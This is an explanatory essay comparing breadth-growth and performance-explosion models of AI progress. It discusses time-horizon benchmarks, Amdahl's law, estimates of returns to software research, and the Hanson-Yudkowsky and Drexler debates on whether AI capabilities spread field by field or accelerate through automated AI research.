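# Breadth Growth and Performance Explosion: Two Models of How AI Capabilities Advance

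## What the two models claim and what they measure

People who study AI progress mostly agree that it has been fast, but they disagree about its shape. Much of that disagreement is about which of two models describes it better.

In the *breadth growth* model, AI advances mainly by learning to do more kinds of work. For example, a system that writes code learns to keep accounts, then to plan a delivery route, and each new field requires its own data and trial and error. Progress can be quick, but progress in one field does not drive progress in the others.

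In the *performance explosion* model, progress accelerates first in a narrow set of fields, especially AI research. Once AI is good enough at improving AI, better systems do better research, which produces still better systems. Eventually, this accelerates progress in every other field too.

Both names are descriptive labels that few of the people whose views fit them would use. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes Good's passage and argues that hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence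 Explosion?* (2025), the researchers Eth and Davidson make the more guarded argument that feedback loops could overcome the diminishing returns that normally slow research.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan came close to the breadth model in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He said that AI systems can learn to handle the unusual cases they get wrong, but that this learning will often have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, which imposes a speed limit. His claim is about where learning happens, but it also leads to breadth growth, because if AI has to learn each field by working in it, it will take up fields one by one.

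### Tasks, benchmarks and time horizons

A task is a piece of work with an end and a way to tell whether it succeeded. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, adds that a task must not split trivially into independent pieces. So a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be one long task when each repair exposes a new fault.

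*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of tasks that AI can do to a stated standard. *Performance* is how well, fast or cheaply AI does a task that it can already do. The same improvement can count as either, depending on the standard. If a system's legal summaries improve from passable to excellent, that is a gain in performance if the standard was passable, but a gain in coverage if it was excellent.

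Falling prices have the same effect. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that lasts, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. A firm with $300,000 to spend would then count the job as newly possible, even if AI had gained no new ability.

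Nobody can test AI on every task, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too near the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also tend to consist of tidy tasks, because a program has to be able to mark the answers. A high score shows that a model can do most of the tasks in the benchmark, but not how much other work resembles those tasks.

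The best-known attempt at a more meaningful scale is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the AI on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\log T)}}$$

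Here $T$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ is negative because AIs fail more often on longer tasks. The 50% horizon is the $T$ at which $\alpha+\beta\log T=0$. The *success-duration slope*, set by $\beta$, is how fast an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer for humans.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people misread it as how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

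The figure also depends on the field. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rising horizon is best read as growing coverage of one area of work, measured only by task length.

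### Three questions that people run together

- Does AI gain new tasks, or does it get better at old ones?
- Do gains spread evenly over tasks, or do they jump on a few?
- Does progress feed back into AI research strongly enough to accelerate?

People drawn to breadth growth will tend to answer "new tasks", "evenly" and "no", while those who expect an explosion will tend to give the opposite answers. But a person can answer each question independently of the others.

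*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) names the two extreme patterns of AI progress: crashing waves, where gains are concentrated in a few areas, and rising tides, where they spread evenly. How evenly gains spread depends partly on *transfer*, which is improvement in one field that comes from training or progress in another. In Asterisk, Cotra pressed Narayanan on whether better models might carry over what they learn in fields where data is easy to collect to other fields.

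Sources use the terms for feedback inconsistently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. This definition is broad enough to include a coding assistant that saves one researcher an afternoon. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), written for a general audience, the same term implies a rapid explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a stricter term, *software intelligence explosion*, for a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

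The word "acceleration" needs care here. Write $A$ for the level of AI technology. Ordinary exponential growth is $dA/dt = gA$, the same percentage every year. In an explosion the percentage itself climbs, as in

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = gA^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon>0.$$

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and in theory it reaches infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that in natural, finite systems, friction typically turns such growth into an S-curve long before then.

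If AI did AI research, the kind of growth that followed would depend on the *returns to software research*, or $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1, because each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to supply the next doubling, and slows if $r$ is below 1. Marketplace reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. A one-time speed-up like this is weak evidence of which kind of growth is under way, because a pace that doubles once and then holds steady is still exponential growth, only steeper.

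Performance can jump on one test without a feedback loop behind it. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how this routinely happens. Researchers notice that a new evaluation has come within reach of current techniques, focus heavily on it, and make training data that closely resembles the test. The score then jumps. The essay calls this a normal technological process, and the jump gives no reason to expect the next one sooner.

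Coverage can also explode. If AI systems gathered the data and built the practice exercises for new occupations, and got faster at this with every occupation they learned, the number of covered tasks would grow at a rising rate. This would be as much a feedback loop as Good's, even if the AI did none of those tasks better than a competent human worker.

Coverage can also rise quickly without any loop. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could still do, so three doublings would leave roughly 7% of it. No full list of AI research tasks exists, so he has to assume that research work is spread over short and long tasks much as METR's test suite is. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but even if it is well off, steady growth in the time horizon can look like a sudden jump in coverage.

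### Ten tasks

Coverage and performance are separate quantities, but the value of each depends on the other. Suppose a project has ten tasks that must be done in sequence, and each takes a person one day, so the project takes ten days without AI.

| What AI does | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one task instantaneous | 9 | 1.11 times |
| Does nine tasks at double speed | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 1.82 times |
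| Makes nine tasks instantaneous | 1 | 10 times |

Infinite speed on one task buys less than a modest doubling on nine. If $c$ is the share of the work that AI covers and $s$ is how many times faster than a person it works, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}.$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With $c$ at 0.1, the speed-up can't exceed 1.11, however large $s$ is. With $c$ at 0.9, raising $s$ from 2 to infinity lifts the speed-up from 1.82 to 10, so high performance matters much more. Conversely, an AI that covers all ten tasks at exactly human speed saves no time.

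In the bottom row of the table, the tenth task takes up all of the remaining day. It is a *bottleneck task*, one that AI cannot do and that limits the output of the whole process. Speeding up the other nine tasks further does not help until AI can do the tenth or people find a way around it.

Unlike the toy project, real laboratories can move money and people to whatever work is left. The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which works through a case where machines of all kinds do half of the research tasks and take a third of the budget. If those machines became infinitely productive without taking on new tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Extending them to every task at their present productivity would give the same speedup. If both changes happened, there would be no limit to the speedup.

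Between these cases, research speeds up at most fourfold if infinitely productive machines take over a quarter of the tasks that humans now do, and at most 225 times if they take over 90%. The second limit is far higher than the toy project's 10 because spending shifts to the tasks that humans still do. Spending ten times as much per task on the remaining tenth of the human tasks gives a factor of 100, and infinite productivity on the tasks that machines already did multiplies that by 2.25.

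These numbers depend on how badly a weak task drags down the rest. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, the scarce input dominates. The setting in Jones's example implies a value of 0.5, which he defends with an earlier estimate across hundreds of scientific and technological fields that had a median of about that value. That estimate is based on differences between the people in research teams, and machines may behave differently. Tadepalli applies similar reasoning to AI research itself and concludes that an explosion there needs both coverage and performance to rise fast enough.

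### Take-off, and the trouble with "capability"

*Take-off* is the period in which AI goes from doing part of human work to far surpassing people at nearly all of it. An explosion in AI research could make take-off short. If AI has to learn field by field, take-off should last longer, depending on how fast it masters each one. Sarma and colleagues list the speed of capability gain among the main points on which forecasters of advanced AI disagree. They attribute only part of the wider disagreement to differing definitions, because people in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

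Some of the confusion comes from the word "capability". Tadepalli uses it to mean coverage, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. If a model starts to write better code with the same amount of computing, he counts the gain as "efficiency". According to Tadepalli, Eth and Davidson count both new tasks and greater competence at old ones as capability, and use "efficiency" only for reaching a given level with less computing. Other writers use "capability" loosely for overall ability. An author who reports that capability is growing quickly may therefore mean that AI can do more tasks, or only that it does the same tasks better.

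## The case for a performance explosion led by AI research

Good (1966) thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at all intellectual work. He thought people would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute his argument, which only concerns what happens once the machine exists. However, the argument doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve. Even if a machine can design a better one, each new design might take twice as long as the last, or bring only half as large an improvement. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes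 an explosion in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn, but his description doesn't specify how long a generation takes.

Good's machine already beats people at every kind of intellectual work before the explosion starts. The modern argument drops this requirement. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," according to Situational Awareness. An AI that cannot run a biology laboratory can still improve the software behind its successor, and the successor can take on biology.

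### Why AI research would go first

AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Situational Awareness describes the job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, programming experiments to test them, interpreting the results and starting again. None of these steps needs a robot. The essay adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were very simple, such as adding a network layer's input back to its output. This is weaker evidence, because an idea that fits in one line of code may still have taken years of failed experiments to find.

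*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the same case more cautiously. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The field has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have more data on their own work than on anyone else's. These companies also have a strong motive to get ahead of their rivals, which automation would help them do.

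AI research ideas can also be tested quickly. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the change helped, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive physical experiments. A company can also use a better model for research almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to manufacture and install. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software, by which they mean data, algorithms, code and research processes.

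### The loop, step by step

Suppose AI can do all of AI research as well as the best people, and the stock of chips stays fixed. The first step in the loop is a much larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (short fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

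This estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, but the first such systems may cost far more. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and the workforce would grow as running costs fell.

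Next, the workforce improves the software. Some improvements let a model run on less compute, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make training more efficient, so the same chips can produce a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to software quality in both cases, though they call the assumption potentially questionable for more capable models. They calculate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

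The larger workforce then looks for further improvements, which are harder to find because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Eth and Davidson show the two possible outcomes with a toy model. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months to produce it. If the one after needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

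Suppose instead that each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third takes just over a month. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if nothing intervened, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, which doubles each time.

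### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to software research, $r$, express this contest as one number. If $A$ is software efficiency and $R$ is cumulative research effort, then

$$A \propto R^{\,r}.$$

Doubling $A$ therefore requires $2^{1/r}$ times the cumulative effort, and each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. If twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, with no duplicated effort, the time per doubling changes by the factor

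$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}.$$

At $r=1$ the factor is exactly 1, and growth is exponential. At $r=1.5$ each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, and at $r=0.8$ about 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, as Eth and Davidson suppose in their examples, these small differences soon add up:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
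|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 months | 2 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 months | 0.40 months | 4.4 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even in the top row this takes only about two years, so $r$ below 1 rules out a self-sustaining explosion but still allows very fast progress for a time. Eth and Davidson calculate that at $r=0.7$, with the same first month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. They compare this very roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also benefits from more and better chips.

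### What the estimates of r rest on

Nobody can yet measure $r$ under full automation, so researchers estimate it from the years when people did the work. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate $r$ for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an $r$ of 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular suspicion.

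Their more relevant evidence is about image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and obtained a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson adjust these figures by judgement. They first raise them to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the data leave out many improvements made after a model's main training and because efficiency measures understate the value of new abilities. They then lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power grew throughout the period but would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. This range includes values below and above the threshold of 1, so $r$ could be on either side. Eth and Davidson still call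 such an explosion "at least decently likely" if people do not prevent it.

The estimates that Chan and colleagues use come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill compared growth in the number of published papers with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language modelling. Their central estimates of $r$ run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, span the threshold.

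Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. This technique came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the work behind it. Efficiency data are also poor, and Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold. Ho and Whitfill give computing two-thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending. If staff get the remaining third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, and $r$ is about 0.96. Two reasonable measures of effort therefore put $r$ for language models on opposite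 sides of 1.

All these estimates also leave open how much a fixed supply of computing power would limit experiments. Under one simple assumption from Ho and Whitfill, this limit would cut every estimate to a third of its value, putting them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the same limit with data from four AI companies. Chan and colleagues conclude from that work that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they must.

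### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

The best-known forecast in the paper by Chan and colleagues is that AI progress would reach ten times its present pace within about 1.5 years if $r$ stayed at the estimated levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

To get there they use a formula from the economics of innovation:

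$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is the effective research workforce, $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ sets how much faster research goes when the workforce grows. Under full automation, $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate of software is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate increases only if $\lambda>\beta$, or equivalently $r=\lambda/\beta>1$.

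Averaging across Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the initial doubling time is 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of training efficiency, the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 17 months.

A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Keeping $r$ at the same average of 1.39 and lowering $\lambda$ changes the forecast considerably:

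| $\lambda$ | Pace after doubling the workforce | Software gain needed for tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 2.6 times | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 15 million-fold | 44 months |

So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If much of the research effort is duplicated, an explosion could take years to gather speed even if $r$ is well above 1.

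The starting pace matters too. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year, which means efficiency doubles every 4.6 to 7.6 months. At the slow end of that range, the 17 months become about 29. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers replace thousands of people. Eth and Davidson guess that such a jump could by itself cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

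Training time could also slow the loop. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can sometimes improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and they can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain cuts training time to a third and still leaves a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much these workarounds can help.

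Their paper matters mainly because senior people at rival AI companies and prominent academics jointly judged the possibility serious enough to prepare for, while calling the evidence preliminary and mixed. It adds little independent evidence about $r$, because Eth and Davidson co-wrote it and its values for $r$ come from Ho and Whitfill.

### The objection from diminishing returns

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the rate of progress has taken far more researchers over time. If AI research works the same way, a vast automated workforce might only maintain today's pace, or cause a burst of progress that soon fades.

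People who expect an explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, but they reply that $r$ already takes this into account, and that a field can need more and more researchers while $r$ stays well above 1. For hardware, for example, Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson, possibly too high, that each doubling of cumulative research spending has halved the cost of computing about seven times. Hardware progress still did not explode, because better chips only helped the people who designed the next ones. An AI that could do all of AI research would replace human researchers, so better software would directly enlarge the research workforce.

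In its second reply, Situational Awareness argues that going from a few hundred researchers at a leading company to 100 million automated ones would be a far larger increase than any field has needed to sustain its progress. It would be a strange coincidence if the growing difficulty of research exactly cancelled this out. This is a good answer to the claim that automation would only maintain today's pace, but it does not show that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, which again depends on $r$.

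The essay expects a million times the research effort to speed up progress about tenfold. With a $\lambda$ of 1.40, a million times as many researchers would instead make progress about 250 million times as fast, which is absurd. Ho and Whitfill explain that the formula puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, whereas real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the formula for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, so its results become less reliable the further the workforce moves beyond the historical data.

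Situational Awareness quotes James Bradbury on a related difficulty. Tens of thousands of academics already do machine learning research, so if more research effort would speed up progress so much, why don't they contribute more to the leading companies' progress? A plausible answer is that academics lack the companies' computing power, but in that case a shortage of computing power could hold back automated researchers too.

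Past values of $r$ may also be a poor guide to the future, because they come from years when computing grew rapidly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most of the gain to many small changes. If Epoch AI is right, progress could slow sharply once computing stops growing. Yet Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this would raise $r$.

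Returns must eventually fall below 1, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and $10^{16}$ times as efficient before reaching effective limits. The 370-fold gain behind the 17-month forecast is well below the low end of that range. The 15 million-fold gain needed at $\lambda=0.5$ is above the low end, so progress might reach those limits before it got to ten times today's pace.

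### From AI research to other fields

In the last step of the argument, an explosion in AI research spreads to other fields. Situational Awareness predicts that the resulting systems will solve robotics, make dramatic advances across science and technology within years, and then set off an explosion in industry. If this is right, AI would become capable across many fields late and quickly, as a by-product of extreme performance in one.

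Chan and colleagues also think that AI could rapidly overtake human experts in most fields, but they consider slower outcomes too. AI might far surpass people in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it does so generally. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for scientific experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulatory approval.

The estimates of $r$ measure how quickly research makes AI software more efficient, usually by the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score. They cannot settle this part of the argument, because a laboratory could improve very quickly by that measure and still lack the data or practical experience its models need to do an accountant's or a nurse's job.

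## The case for progress by widening coverage of tasks

An accountant has to know thousands of specific things, such as which expenses a tax office accepts, how a client's old software numbers its invoices and whom to call when a payment goes missing. If most ability consists of knowledge like this, better research into AI software won't supply it, and AI will advance only as fast as people and machines can gather the knowledge for each kind of work. The best-known defenders of this view disagree about how quickly this can happen, and some expect changes as dramatic as any the performance explosion model predicts.

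### Ability as a stock of tools

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with each other in blog posts about how suddenly AI could overtake people. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an explosive rise in the abilities of one AI system. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design might become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours.

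Hanson mainly objected to the idea that an intelligence explosion could happen in one place. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in AI software architecture, apply it and race ahead. Hanson asked how such a team could become better at innovation than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying hard to innovate.

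A single innovation could have that effect only if it improved nearly everything an AI does, and Hanson doubts that such innovations exist. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. He doesn't think real organisms and industries are as simple as academic accounts, which often reduce a field to its essence.

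In medicine, for example, hospitals depend on the germ theory of disease, but also on thousands of drugs, instruments and procedures that different people developed over many decades. Someone with a brilliant new theory of disease would still have to work out most of the treatments one at a time. If AI is similar, the best system at any moment contains improvements from many teams, and rival teams can copy or buy those improvements. No team would then get far ahead, and AI abilities would grow at the pace of the whole world's effort.

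Yudkowsky replied with an argument from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago, and human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but broadly similar in design. Yet humans practise chemistry and law and have travelled to the Moon, none of which helped their distant ancestors survive. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in general mental machinery can raise ability in a huge number of fields at once. He also pointed out that people have improved their knowledge and tools but have never redesigned their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself and use the better version to make the next redesign.

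Hanson interprets the same history differently. He thinks humans pulled ahead because they could learn from one another, so tools and knowledge accumulated over generations. A person who grew up without this accumulated knowledge would know no chemistry. This is a good reply, but it partly supports Yudkowsky's view. If a small biological change was enough to start the accumulation, a comparable change in AI might start a much faster one, since AI systems can copy what they know instead of teaching it.

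Modern language models fit neither Hanson's picture nor Yudkowsky's well. Developers trained them mainly to predict the next word of a text, and the models became able to translate, write programs and answer legal questions. This counts against Hanson's expectation that useful abilities would come from many separate tools. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning generalised faster and earlier than he had argued it would. However, the models gained this range by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and no AI had to redesign itself.

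An AI can therefore learn by a simple method and still need a vast amount of knowledge. The case for breadth growth depends only on that need. It is strongest for jobs where nobody has written down what the workers know, because an AI cannot learn those jobs from existing text, however good its learning method is.

### Services that make new services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler also pictures advanced AI as a large collection of specialised parts, but he thinks the parts could improve one another very quickly. He calls his model *comprehensive AI services*. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document, designing an aircraft or proving a theorem. The client may be a person or another program, so one large service can draw on many narrower ones.

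Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Most writers imagine it as a property of a single mind, but under his definition a group of services could have it collectively. One program interprets a customer's request for a new service and asks for clarification, while others propose a design, build it, test it and monitor the finished product. Coverage can then approach everything that people want done, even if each system can do only a small part of it.

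The same arrangement can improve AI itself. According to Drexler, AI research consists of loosely connected tasks such as designing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. Suppose engineers build a tool that searches for better architectures, and one of its designs leads to a better coding assistant. The assistant helps them write software that prepares cleaner training data, which they use to train a better version of the search tool.

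AI has now helped engineers build better AI tools to replace the old ones, although no program has changed its own code. At first, people choose the goals and supply most of the ideas. As the tools take over more of the research tasks, people contribute less and each round of improvement takes less time.

Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate learning from doing the work, although people do both with the same brain and so find it natural to imagine an improving AI as an individual that learns on the job. Self-driving cars, for example, can send a central developer data from millions of miles of driving a day. The developer uses the data to train a better driving system and installs it in every car, including cars that have never been in the situations it learned from.

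Drexler's model fits only partly under breadth growth. He expects AI to become general by adding services, but he also considers the automation of AI research the most direct path to Good's intelligence explosion. He sees no obvious limit to how fast AI could improve. Unlike Good, he expects the improvement to happen across a system of tools with no single machine at its centre, and he recommends this arrangement as safer.

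*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives a historical example. Researchers once had to derive the formulas for training each new kind of neural network by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. A software library called Theano automated the algebra, and far more people could then work on deep learning. Better methods for choosing a model's training settings have also often been at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination on a grid.

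Drexler expects only incremental progress from removing any one of these obstacles but a revolution from removing all of them, much as in the ten-task project. So in his model, AI research accelerates strongly only once tools cover most of the work.

Drexler's 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, and he did not foresee that language models would become so general. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The critic took the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, whereas a single model can now translate, summarise and write code. Readers disagreed about what follows from this criticism. One thought Yudkowsky's 2017 scenario of opaque, partly self-modifying neural networks was more prophetic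 than Drexler's. Another still expected AI to improve mostly by assisting human researchers, who would gradually become unnecessary.

Drexler admits in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that he had no idea how strong and general language models could be. He has also conceded that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. But he keeps the services model by giving large models the specialised role of interpreting requests, tracking context and passing work to specialised systems. His example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model coordinates 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

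Developers can widen Biomni's coverage by adding tools, without retraining the language model. This is good evidence that a general model can do more kinds of work when it has tools. Biomni is weaker evidence that developers will train thousands of specialised models, because only some of its software packages contain AI models.

Drexler's argument for specialised models is about cost. If $N$ is the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and $D$ is the amount of training text, the computing needed for training is roughly

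$$C \propto N \times D.$$

Developers usually increase the amount of training data $D$ in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. The compute used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have 10 times as many parameters in total as the single large model, and the 10,000 models would have 100 times as many.

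By the same formula, they would also need 10 or 100 times as much training text in total. If every model learned grammar and general knowledge from the same text, much of the extra capacity would hold duplicate information. Giving each model different text would require someone to find it. Drexler accepts that costs other than computing have held specialisation back, because experts have to choose the data and check the results. He expects AI assistants to make this work much easier, which could start a loop in which coverage itself grows explosively.

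AI may not need to master every task in a job. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler predicts that AI will often get around obstacles by replacing a whole process instead of automating each part of it. A company that switches from paper invoices to automatic payments no longer needs anyone to open envelopes. The share of today's tasks that AI can do may therefore understate how much of today's work it can replace.

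### Targeting one field after another

In his April 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, starts from the observation that today's AI is already broad. He thinks that AI becomes capable in a field when researchers target it, and that each further advance costs more.

Hanson, and Drexler in 2019, attribute breadth to having many separate tools. Lambert thinks a single model can be broad, but that people still have to decide which abilities to improve further. AI research would then be one more field that laboratories have to target, and being good at many other things would not automatically make a model an outstanding researcher.

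If each new field costs more to master than the last, exponential growth in spending can produce only steady growth in coverage. Suppose a laboratory pays $1 million to master its first field, and each later field costs 10% more than the one before. A fixed budget of $10 million a year pays for about seven fields in the first year, four in the second and three in the third. If the budget instead doubles every year, the laboratory adds about seven fields every year. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert similarly expects progress to look more linear than exponential because friction reduces the gains.

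If each field instead cost 10% less than the one before, the total would never exceed $10 million, no matter how many fields the laboratory covered. It could pay for all of them out of its first year's budget. So this version of breadth growth depends on whether costs rise or fall from one field to the next, much as a software intelligence explosion depends on whether $r$ is above 1.

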